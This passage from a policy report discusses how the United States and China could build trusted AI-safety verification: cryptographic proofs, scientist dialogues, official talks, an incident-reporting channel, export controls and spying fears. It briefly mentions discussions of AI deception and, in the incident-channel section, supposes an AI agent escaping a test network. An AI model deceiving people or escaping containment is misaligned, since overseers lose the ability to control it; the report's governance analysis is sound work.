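Shih and colleagues discuss what it would take to develop verification methods that rivals would both trust. A good method is of little use if one side suspects that the other designed it to steal secrets. Cryptographic proofs are a promising place to start because researchers can publish the mathematics and software for everyone to examine, while a finished chip is much harder to examine.

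Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider more broadly which safety research is suitable for sharing. They look at whether cooperation in an area could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. They conclude that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both papers, so the 2026 paper does not independently confirm that conclusion.

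The same three concerns can separate safer verification projects from riskier ones. Joint work on a tamper-proof seal for a power meter is safer because it reveals nothing about how to train a better model. Joint work on a biological-weapons test is riskier because the questions may contain dangerous knowledge. A joint search for flaws in secure chips is also riskier, because a team that found one could save it for an attack instead of reporting it. If both sides agreed to use only open designs and test equipment made for the purpose, a hidden flaw would be less useful to whoever found it.

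Scientists from both countries can already discuss such projects at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), organised by the Safe AI Forum. Participants include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. At a 2024 meeting in Venice, participants called for international funds to support research on AI safety and verification. In July 2025 they met in Shanghai, in partnership with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. According to IDAIS, they discussed AI deception and called for urgent cooperation to keep advanced AI controllable.

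These are statements by eminent scientists, and no government has to act on them. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its official AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together.

### What the two countries have done so far

Shih and colleagues also draw on lessons from past cooperation. On AI, the longest-running contacts have been unofficial. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) recount in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* that Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have held 14 rounds of talks since October 2019. Each side also published three reports on the meaning of AI terms. This work is useful preparation for verification, because two governments cannot check a claim if they understand its words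 differently.

Official contacts have been rarer. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) says they discussed the technology's risks and how to govern it globally, and calls the meeting a cautious but meaningful step. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, however, says that the meeting produced no meaningful progress and that Foreign Ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation.

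In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement shows that the two countries can accept a common principle about AI, but it would be extremely hard to verify, because the software that helps command nuclear forces is among the last things either military would show the other.

The official dialogue then lapsed until Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new one. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks, given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents there had been.

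In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next meeting is due by November. Neither side agreed to slow anything down, according to SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). Before the talks, Trump had written of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is". China's foreign ministry had dismissed American proposals for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

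The agenda has since become somewhat more specific. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Talks on both subjects could eventually lead to the kind of commitments that Shih and colleagues want to make checkable.

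The incident channel relies on each country to report its own problems. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe it as a system for notifying the other side of AI incidents that threaten national security. If one country reports that an AI agent has escaped from one of its test networks, the other can look for the agent in its own systems. Without that report, the other country may never learn of the escape. The channel could still be a useful first exercise, because the two sides would have to agree on what counts as an incident and how much detail a warning should contain.

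### Export controls, spying and authority

American export controls make China suspicious of the whole subject. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. American critics, meanwhile, expect Beijing to use the talks to object to the controls, according to ChinaFile.

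Thorbecke wants to keep AI safety separate from the economic contest, but that has not happened so far. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September exchanges on AI as part of consultations on economic and trade issues, and Bessent's counterpart was Vice-Premier He Lifeng.

Export controls would also complicate declarations, the simplest kind of verification. To declare all its AI chips honestly, China would have to include the smuggled ones. American officials could use the list to find the smugglers and close their routes, so China would have a reason to leave those chips out even if it intended to keep the agreement. The two governments could agree that nobody may use a declaration to enforce export controls, but an American administration might find that promise hard to defend at home.

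Fear of spying affects even the talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value the talks for what they reveal about Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say as little as possible. Lim and Kok add that accusations of AI theft are part of the rivalry. Cryptographic proofs could ease the fear of spying because they limit what the other side learns, while joint audits could make it worse.

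It is also unclear who could commit each country to verification. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that after the May summit, Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

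Two officials can set up a channel for warnings, but verification would need more authority. Somebody in Washington would need a private company's consent, or the legal power to compel it, to open its data centre to Chinese inspectors. Somebody in Beijing would need similar authority over Chinese companies and, if the agreement covered them, military sites. Each side would also need an office to receive and judge technical evidence and decide whether to accuse the other of cheating.
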